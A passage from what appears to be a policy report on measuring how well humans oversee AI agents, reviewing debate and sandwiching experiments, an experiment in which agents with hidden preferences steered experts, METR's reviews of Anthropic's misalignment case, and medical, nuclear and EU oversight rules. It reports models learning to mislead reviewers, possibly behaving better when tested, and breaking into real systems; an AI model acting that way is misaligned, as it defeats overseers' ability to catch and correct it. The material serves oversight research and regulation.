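The training reduced the number of errors that get past the reviewers. But the miss rate is now ten times as high, although the reviewers are exactly as skilled as before. A developer that still quoted the old detection rate of 94% would badly overstate the share of errors the reviewers catch. If the model deliberately made only subtle errors, the miss rate would be 90%.

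A larger test of ordinary errors wouldn't show how often overseers miss subtle ones. Catching all 299 errors in a test normally shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 1%. But if only three of the 299 were subtle, the upper limit for subtle errors is 63%. The test sets no limit for kinds of error it didn't include.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people with limited time to judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained on human approval. The model became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and by 18 on programming problems. The time limits probably made people easier to convince, but reviewers at work are often short of time too.

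### Sandwiching

How can anyone test oversight of a model that knows more than its reviewers? Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a method in a 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. It works like this:

1. The researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than non-experts, but experts can still establish the right answer.
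2. Non-experts supervise the model without help from the experts. They may question it, ask another model to criticise it or use whatever other method is being tested.
3. The experts, or an answer key that the non-experts haven't seen, score the final answers.
4. The researchers compare that score with the scores of the non-experts alone and the model alone.
5. If the supervised answers fall short of the experts', the researchers change the method and try again.

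The experts supply only the ground truth and take no part in the supervision, because the test simulates a time when no expert can help.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early oversight test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long texts that they had little time to read. With the assistant, they did substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone. This was encouraging because many pairings of people and AI do worse than the better partner does alone.

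Sandwiching has two limitations as evidence. First, researchers can score the answers only where experts still know more than the model, so any claim about a model that surpasses the experts is an extrapolation. Researchers can artificially widen the gap between what the reviewers and the model know, for example by letting only the model read a text, but this is a simpler handicap than lacking an education in the subject. Second, the method tests oversight only of the errors the model happens to make, and an assistant that is merely unreliable is easier to supervise than one that argues for a wrong answer as well as it can.

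### Debate and AI-written critiques

Debate addresses the second limitation by having an AI system argue for the wrong answer on purpose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. The proposal depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

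Most of the early experiments with human judges used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people wrote one argument for each answer, and reading the arguments didn't make the judges more accurate. Later experiments let the debaters reply to each other over several rounds and hid the text from the judges, except for passages the debaters quoted. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters.

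| Experiment | Judges' accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 84% | 74% with one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 60% with no arguments at all |

The gains of 10 and 28 points come from different comparisons, so they don't show that AI debaters are better than human ones. Having one adviser is closer to ordinary oversight, in which a reviewer hears only from the AI that did the work. The 74% is an average over honest and dishonest advice, so the miss rate may be high. For example, judges who were right 95% of the time with an honest adviser and 53% with a dishonest one would also average 74%, but would accept nearly half of the wrong answers.

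Even with debate, the wrong side won 16% of the time in one experiment and 12% in the other. Debate greatly improved judgment, but these error rates are far too high for overseeing an agent that can delete databases.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, tested debate on subjects about which people already have strong opinions, instead of hidden texts. People with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change judged factual claims after talking either to two AI advisers on opposite sides or to a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over the single adviser, but the human judges were still right only about 70% of the time. The gain was largest among people with mainstream views, at up to 15 points on COVID-19 claims, compared with about 5 points among sceptics. A debate test on neutral questions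 may therefore overstate how well reviewers will do when they care about the answer.

Critiques are a simpler form of help, in which one AI points out possible flaws in another's work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they could read AI-written critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, tested critiques of computer code, including code with deliberately inserted bugs. The AI critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

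In that experiment, the AI did most of the detecting, and the humans lowered the false alarm rate. That is useful, but if the critic misses a bug, the person will usually miss it too. The company is therefore relying on the critic for its safety claim, so it needs to test what the critic misses.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in AI-written answers. People were more accurate with an AI assistant, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They judged better when to trust it if it showed only the search results and evidence. A developer that wants an independent human check might do better to hide the assistant's conclusion.

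### What developers report about approvals

Debate and critiques are still mostly experimental. In ordinary use, people oversee agents mainly by approving their actions or interrupting them, and Anthropic has published figures on this for Claude Code, its programming agent. Vidmar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why* that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests, and concludes that approval had become a reflex.

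It may well have, but the figure alone can't show whether people were checking, and neither can override rates. How long users spent on each request would be better evidence, because someone who approves a 200-line script after two seconds hasn't read it.

The Decoder also reports Anthropic's finding that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of its work steps and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also let it work without manual approval more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That could be a sensible use of attention, but it works only for problems that users can see in time to stop them.

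Among businesses and developers who use Anthropic's models through its programming interface, some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code. On complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer), the share was 67%. Oversight was therefore less common where mistakes are probably harder to spot. These percentages measure whether a person was involved, which doesn't show that the person could judge the action.

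### Experts who took the agent's side

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment on how far experts defer to an agent when there is no single right answer. It describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

To test it, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code assessing an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended expanding it or ending it. The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

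- measuring success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost
- comparing farms by adjusting their levels of output or by comparing their changes over time
- covering all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- weighting farms by how much they produce or counting each one equally

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the instructions also told it not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants didn't know the agent had been given a preference.

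They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be 50%, because a coin flip matches anybody's choice half the time. Suppose the agent determines a share s of the choices and has no effect on the rest. Then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86, so s is 0.72. This agrees with the paper's main estimate that the agent's preference changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points.

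The sample of 50 people is small but sufficient for an effect this large. They made about 200 analytical choices in total, and even if each person's choices were strongly correlated (ρ = 0.4), the 95% interval around 86% would run from about 79% to 93%. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, though KIberblick notes that the first 17 participants had already started by then.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at around 20 points, and wasn't statistically significant. With so few people, the data are compatible with no effect or with one of more than 30 points. The agent may have influenced the recommendation mostly through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned to the agent alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

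Afterwards, participants could mostly report their decisions correctly, and over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. So a reviewer's written reasons are poor evidence of independent judgment, even if the reviewer is sincere.

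The 86% figure isn't a miss rate, because both options were reasonable and following the agent wasn't a mistake. An expert with no strong view might sensibly go along with it. The experiment therefore can't show how often these people would have accepted bad advice. In *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, Heil (2026) discusses an essay by Nicolai Foss, which also cautions that the study covered one task with no real consequences and that the hidden instructions made the agent's preferences stronger than usual.

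An agent without the hidden instructions can still favor certain approaches. Heil reports that in supplementary simulations, such an agent chose the same combination of approaches in 91% of 123 runs. If three departments use that agent and all recommend the same investment, their agreement may reflect the agent's habits rather than three separate judgments.

The design can also measure an AI's influence on reviewers when nobody can score their decisions as right or wrong. A company could randomise which of two acceptable options its AI recommends and count how often reviewers choose the recommended one. If they nearly always do, they are adding little judgment of their own.

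### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers combine many kinds of evidence when they argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably stop harm from less pervasive misalignment. Those barriers include reviews of proposed code changes, automated monitoring, isolated test environments and software that blocks dangerous actions, so checking by reviewers is only a small part of the case.

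*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It also notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its chemical and biological safeguards. That gap concerned a different risk, but it illustrates why a safety case needs evidence that each barrier is still working.

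METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

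Someone can consistently accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the evidence for it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and its developer runs a test that never gives a false alarm. If the test detects misalignment 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it detects misalignment only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. Someone who doubts the test can still believe that harm is unlikely because the model isn't yet capable of causing it. But that reason weakens as models become more capable, even if the tests and reviewers get no worse.

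In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was already about how sensitive the tests were. METR thought the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

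The October review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Redaction had a greater effect on METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

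Outside assessment can uncover what a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. While collecting material for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case.

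### How much weight human review can carry

The case for human review is that AI can now help people do it. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic, and about 4,000 to read the 481 million in the whole search. With an AI doing the first reading, people can concentrate on the few cases that look serious. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, for example when a computer can verify each step of a mathematical proof. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, so stronger models might make assisted reviewers better.

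There are also good reasons to give human review little weight in a safety argument for the strongest models. The debate experiments used questions with known answers, and a debater always argued for the correct one. If two copies of a model share a blind spot, neither may raise the point that would settle the question. An AI that filters millions of transcripts for human reviewers may likewise miss the same problems as the AI that wrote them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests don't resolve this, because training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

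Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone can determine if the work is correct. When experts, outcomes or a proof checker can establish this, a developer can measure how well assisted reviewers do, including on errors chosen to be hard for them, and the result should carry weight for that kind of work. Otherwise, assisted review may still prevent some harm, but the developer has no measured miss rate for its safety argument. Improvement with more skilled debaters is a reason to keep testing the method, but it can't supply that rate, because the trend comes from reading-comprehension questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

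## What regulators and safety-critical industries accept as proof

Regulators rarely ask for a measured miss rate, even for work where it could be measured. Rules for AI mostly describe what reviewers must be able to do. Older rules for medical devices and nuclear plants require tests with real users. The chemical industry limits how much safety a company may credit to a person.

### What Article 14 requires

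Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it in use. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, reproduce the full text. It requires the provider to enable reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

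- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its outputs correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system in a safe state

Every item describes an ability. The article doesn't state how often reviewers must succeed, how many of them a provider should test, or how many errors they should face.

The Act sets stricter requirements for the AI itself. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and the technical documentation must give the system's expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups of people. A provider could include reviewers in those tests, but the Act doesn't require this. The provider may therefore have to document that its AI is wrong 5% of the time, but not what share of those errors reviewers catch.

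Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can make exceptions for police, border and asylum work. But the two people may miss the same false matches, and the article doesn't require anyone to test them as a pair.

### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

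These rules don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

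One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. The standard on oversight will therefore probably decide what counts as enough evidence for most providers.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts. A year later, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

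DIN, the German standards body, published the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, so it is unlikely to be final by the end of the year. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists several problems that Article 14 leaves out, such as how quickly a reviewer must react, what to do about overload, and what happens when no human could intervene in time. It also lists a promising clause called "Testing for automation bias", but that clause and the one on awareness together take up less than a page, which leaves little room to specify how many reviewers and errors a test needs.

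ISO/IEC is also preparing an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105. It released a draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), in November 2025, with comments due by February 2026. The draft covers organisations of every type, but it offers guidance and sets no requirements that an organisation could fail. National authorities have also published advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes its guideline on oversight as practical recommendations until the harmonised standards are approved.

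### Checklists or tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum expected future compliance checks to fall somewhere between checklists and observed tests. With a checklist, an auditor checks whether the reviewer has been told about automation bias and trained on the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. In an observed test, researchers watch reviewers supervise the system for a set time and record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions.

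Checklists are cheap and familiar, but an organisation can tick every box without its reviewers catching anything. Langer and colleagues also doubt that anyone could write a complete one, because each item leads to others without a natural end. An item on training, for example, leads to items on which skills, how many hours and how recently. How often an auditor should repeat the checklist is also unclear.

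Tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they cost more and require people who can run and interpret experiments. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and after every software update or change of staff, the organisation has to decide whether to test again. Langer and colleagues add that a reliable conclusion often takes several studies, so regulators may need meta-analyses, although they can't use an average across studies to certify a particular hospital's reviewers.

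Both approaches face requirements that nobody knows how to score. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, small businesses won't know whether they comply. They also warn that almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always defend its design in hindsight as the best possible.

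One proposal is to combine checklists with tests, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. In the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, the professionals knew about the AI's bias, so an auditor would have ticked the box for awareness. Yet they followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one. It would be safer to decide when a test is necessary based on the severity of the possible harm, and to use the checklist as a first step that can rule out an oversight arrangement but not approve it.

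Gaube and colleagues offer a template in which an organisation documents who oversees what, and how. They tried it on several cases and intend it for auditors and regulators as well as developers. A completed template makes gaps easier to find, such as an override that nobody has authority to use. It doesn't show how often overseers catch problems, but it would help an auditor decide what to test.

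The cost of testing also depends on the work being reviewed. Most of the expenses that Langer and colleagues describe come from controlled experiments. The company with the AI agents could test its reviewers much more cheaply by planting errors among the thousands of actions they already check each day, although someone would have to write convincing errors. A school that uses AI to help with admissions once a year has no such stream of cases, so the objection about cost is much stronger there.

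### A duty to make reviewers aware

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) could establish in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. It requires the provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the bias, but doesn't require anyone to reduce it.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers, the organisations that use the system, should share this duty with providers. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training, time pressure and the choice of reviewers, all of which can contribute to the bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias, so they argue that the two articles should be read together.

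Testing is also split between the provider and the deployer. A provider can test its screen with a sample of likely users before it sells the system, but only the deployer can find out how its own staff perform during a busy shift. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard mainly addresses organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. One section covers measures for deployers to carry out, but the provider specifies them.

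Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification and simply add a warning to the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether a measure was effective without assessing its result. This is probably the best legal argument for measurement that the current text allows, but it is an interpretation that no court has confirmed.

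They are less hopeful about proving a violation after something has gone wrong. One bad decision doesn't show bias, since careful reviewers also make mistakes. Proving bias takes many decisions, and re-enacting a workplace as an experiment to collect them would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps can show that a review was too quick to be genuine, but a slow review may be just as poor. A deployer that had regularly planted errors to test its reviewers would already have the many decisions a court needs.

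Experts also need to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's own threshold, but the employer may reasonably disagree because one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. With three possible standards of fairness, it is hard to show that a reviewer deferred too much to the AI.

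The duty could even make oversight worse in one respect. A provider worried about automation bias might design its system to make reviewers doubt it, for example by displaying warnings about its reliability. Reviewers would then reject more wrong outputs but also more correct ones, and those mistaken rejections would burden the deployer and the people affected. An auditor who counted only missed errors would record an improvement.

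Some systems are exempt from these duties. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive field isn't high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The Act doesn't define proper review or say how to verify it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias could undermine this kind of review, and that the provider's assessment needs no approval in advance.

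They mainly propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it everywhere. Referring to research would at least keep the rules up to date. Providers still wouldn't know which remedy to choose, because findings often conflict, for example on whether it helps to have people judge first. A provider that took the research seriously would have to test its own system anyway.

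### Fifteen users of a medical device

Medical device makers have long had to show that people can use their products safely. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends a validation test with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If both nurses and patients will use an infusion pump, a manufacturer following this guidance would test at least 15 of each.

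The guidance requires the test to closely match real use. Participants must represent the real users, so the manufacturer's own employees are almost never acceptable. Participants use the final design and perform every critical task, meaning every task where a mistake could cause serious harm. If the real setting is dim, noisy or full of interruptions, the test setting should be too. Participants get only the training that real users would get, followed by a break of an hour or even days, because people forget some of what they learn. They may not think aloud as they work, because users on a ward don't work that way.

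The results should show no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent. If they show such an error, the manufacturer has to provide new data showing that its fix works, not just promise more training or a clearer manual. The FDA prefers design changes because warnings and training rely on people remembering them. For an AI agent, the same preference would favor a rule that stops it from deleting files over a reminder to check deletions carefully.

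The number 15 comes from a study that Faulkner published in 2003, in which 60 people tried out a piece of software. Faulkner then drew 100 samples of various sizes from them and counted how many of the known problems each sample had encountered:

| People in the sample | Problems found, average | Problems found, worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
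| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Each participant beyond the first 15 adds little. But the percentages cover only problems that at least one of the 60 people ran into in one program, so a problem that affects one user in a thousand would probably not be on the list.

The test is therefore good at finding common flaws. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient, and two more say the screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and in the next test nobody makes the mistake. If 15 people took part each time, the improvement is probably real, because if the true error rate were still 20%, there would be only about a 3.5% chance that nobody made the mistake in the second test.

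The FDA's 15-person test can't establish that an error is rare. If all 15 people perform a task correctly, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is still 18%. A flaw that causes errors for one user in twenty has a 46% chance of not appearing in the test. FDA guidance describes the test as mainly qualitative, intended to find the causes of errors rather than to measure how often they happen or compare them with a numerical limit. A sample of 15 should therefore not be used to support a claim about miss rates. For imaging AI, where the question is how accurately doctors read scans, the agency generally expects a separate study with many cases.

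Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, reports that under guidance from May 2026, the maker of a modified device can now sometimes submit a rationale instead of a new test, if it has objective evidence that the existing safeguards still work. That seems reasonable for a new casing. Skipping the test is harder to justify for an update to an AI model, which can change the mistakes the model makes without changing the screen. Evidence that users could spot the old mistakes wouldn't show that they can spot the new ones.

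### Licensed crews in a full simulator

Nuclear regulators need evidence about failures that are too dangerous to stage and too rare to wait for. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), better known as NUREG-0711, sets out the criteria that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use to review the control rooms of companies applying for permits and licences. Its most demanding step is to validate the whole system by having crews run a simulated plant through normal operation, faults and severe accidents.

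The simulator has to match the real control room in nearly everything, down to the noise of the air-handling units and the delay before a reading appears. It includes controls and displays that the test doesn't need, because they can affect how people use the ones next to them. The participants should be people like those who will run the plant, such as licensed operators, not engineers or trainers. The NRC also excludes members of the design team, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen for their skill. Participants train until their performance stops improving, but never on the test scenarios.

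The company must state in advance the criterion for each measure and its source, which may be an engineering requirement, an existing system known to be acceptable, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgment. Some measures are pass/fail, while others only help to explain errors. If crews fall short on a pass/fail measure, the company has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted. People other than the original analysts check the analysis.

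Most of this would transfer well to AI. A company could set a required detection rate based on the harm it can tolerate and commit to that rate before testing, though none of the AI rules described so far requires this. NUREG-0711 also covers both wrong actions and failures to act, whereas most laboratory experiments on AI advice cover only wrong actions.

Its weakness is again the small number of people. NRC advises against assigning scenarios to crews at random, because randomisation controls bias only when there are quite a lot of crews. It has companies balance the scenarios by hand instead, which is sensible for a small test. But if ten crews each face the same emergency once and all handle it, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 26%. The company's case must therefore also rely on engineering analysis and automatic safety systems.

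NRC asks for a margin of error because performance may vary more in a real plant than in a simulator test. The company must also document the test's limitations and how they could affect its conclusions. One limitation NRC gives as an example is that a simulator has no conflict between productivity and safety. For people who oversee AI agents, that conflict may be the main problem. Users who turn on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts are choosing productivity, but they might well read every prompt in a simulator.

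### A tenfold limit on the operator

Chemical plants and refineries assume that people fail fairly often and limit how much the safety case can depend on them. Their engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis, in which they estimate how often a dangerous event would begin and multiply that by the chance that each independent safeguard fails.

Suppose a faulty valve would overfill a tank once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and an operator has time to close the inlet. By convention, engineers assume this response fails one time in ten, which reduces the frequency of overflows to once in 100 years. Adding a separate automatic shut-off that fails one time in 100 reduces it to once in 10,000 years.

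Engineers usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. One basis for this limit is the international standard IEC 61511, which caps the credit for an ordinary control system at a factor of ten, and most alarms run through such a system. To claim a tenfold reduction, the company should be able to show that the alarm works independently of the fault, that the operator knows what to do, and that there is enough time to do it. To claim more, the company generally has to design the alarm as safety equipment and provide more evidence.

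The limit guards against overestimating the operators. However good they are, a company needs other safeguards for anything very dangerous. For the company whose AI agents take about 3,650 harmful actions a year, a tenfold reduction would leave 365. If it can tolerate only one a year, it needs other barriers that reduce the number by another factor of 365.

But the one-in-ten failure rate is a convention, and nobody has to measure it at the plant in question. If operators actually fail four times in ten, the tank overflows four times as often as the analysis predicts. Reviewers of AI often fail more than one time in ten. A detection rate of 80% reduces harm fivefold, and the physicians who missed about 42% of a broken AI's errors reduced harm by a factor of only 2.4. To show by testing that its reviewers reduce harm tenfold, a company would need to give them at least 29 test errors and have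 them catch every one.

The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If an AI monitor and the reviewer both rely on an agent's own summary of its actions, a misleading summary can cause both to fail.

### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection

European data protection law had to define real human involvement before the AI Act existed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with serious effects on a person if they are based solely on automated processing. A company could otherwise avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve", so guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

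In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the ruling, the agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender's final decision was decisively based on it, even if an employee had full power to depart from the score. A company could therefore meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still breach the GDPR.

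Although the court didn't ask for a measurement, a company could answer its question with data by randomising which of two acceptable options the AI recommends. If the recommendation had little influence on the final decision, that would show that the reviewer was independent of the AI, but not that the decision was accurate, because a reviewer who ignores the AI may still decide badly.

The most specific guidance comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is meant for the EU's own institutions, and it does include measured performance. It suggests that they:

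- track indicators such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides
- regularly inject anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond
- test operators' decisions without the automated system
- audit a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, covering different outcomes

The EDPS also recommends workload limits, protection from reprisals for operators who stop the system, and a review of the oversight protocol whenever the system is updated. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS considers it unfit for use until it is fixed, a rule that could usefully appear in every AI law.

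However, the checklist is for self-assessment and is expressly not a formal compliance tool. It sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't specify how many anomalies to inject. An institution could inject five, see its operators catch them all and tick the box, even though the upper limit on the miss rate would be 45%. Some of the indicators, such as the frequency of overrides, are also weak evidence. Still, an institution that followed the checklist with large enough samples would have better evidence than any of the other AI rules described here requires.

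### Outside auditors in the United States

The United States has chosen voluntary commitments. In September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

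As announced, these commitments concern who does the checking and don't include a measured detection rate for human reviewers, though the minimum standards could add one. Financial auditors assess whether a control is well designed, then check a sample of transactions to see whether it worked in practice. An auditor of human oversight could similarly plant errors and check whether reviewers catch them. If the standards require only that a review procedure exist, the audit will be a checklist that doesn't test whether the procedure works.

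It is also unclear how independent the auditors are, since the companies hire them. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can reach critical conclusions under such arrangements, but also that a company can withhold the evidence behind those conclusions.

### The regimes compared

Only the medical-device and nuclear regimes make a company test people before approval, and neither requires a sample large enough to show that a miss rate is low.

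| Regime | Evidence required | Sample | Realism | Retesting | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | A design that enables effective oversight; no detection rate | None set | None set | New assessment after a substantial modification | Usually the provider; outside bodies for some systems |
| US medical devices | A test of critical tasks with no serious errors that a better design could prevent | At least 15 people per user group | Final design, realistic conditions | After design changes, unless other objective evidence is enough | FDA reviews the manufacturer's test |
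| US nuclear control rooms | Crews meet criteria set in advance | Operators who represent the plant's staff | Full simulator that closely matches the plant | When changes affect operators' tasks | NRC staff review the company's test |
| Process industry | Reasons to expect a response to the alarm; credit usually limited to tenfold | None; a conventional failure rate | No test required | When the company reviews its hazard analysis | The company's analysts, with inspection by regulators |
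| EDPS checklist (voluntary) | Detection rates, injected anomalies, audited logs | None set; 10% of logs as an example | Anomalies injected where this is safe | Regular exercises; new review after updates | The institution itself, plus independent audits |
| US accord (voluntary) | Safety teams and outside audits; standards for controls due in January 2027 | None announced | None announced | None announced | Auditors hired by the companies |

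## A standard of evidence for oversight claims

Companies depend on people to check AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. No AI rule described so far would require the operators of these systems to show that their human evaluators catch a particular share of errors.

The standard proposed here would. It borrows from medical devices, nuclear control rooms, chemical plants and research on testing AI agents, but the combination is new, several of its numbers are judgment calls, and no regulator has adopted it. It has seven requirements:

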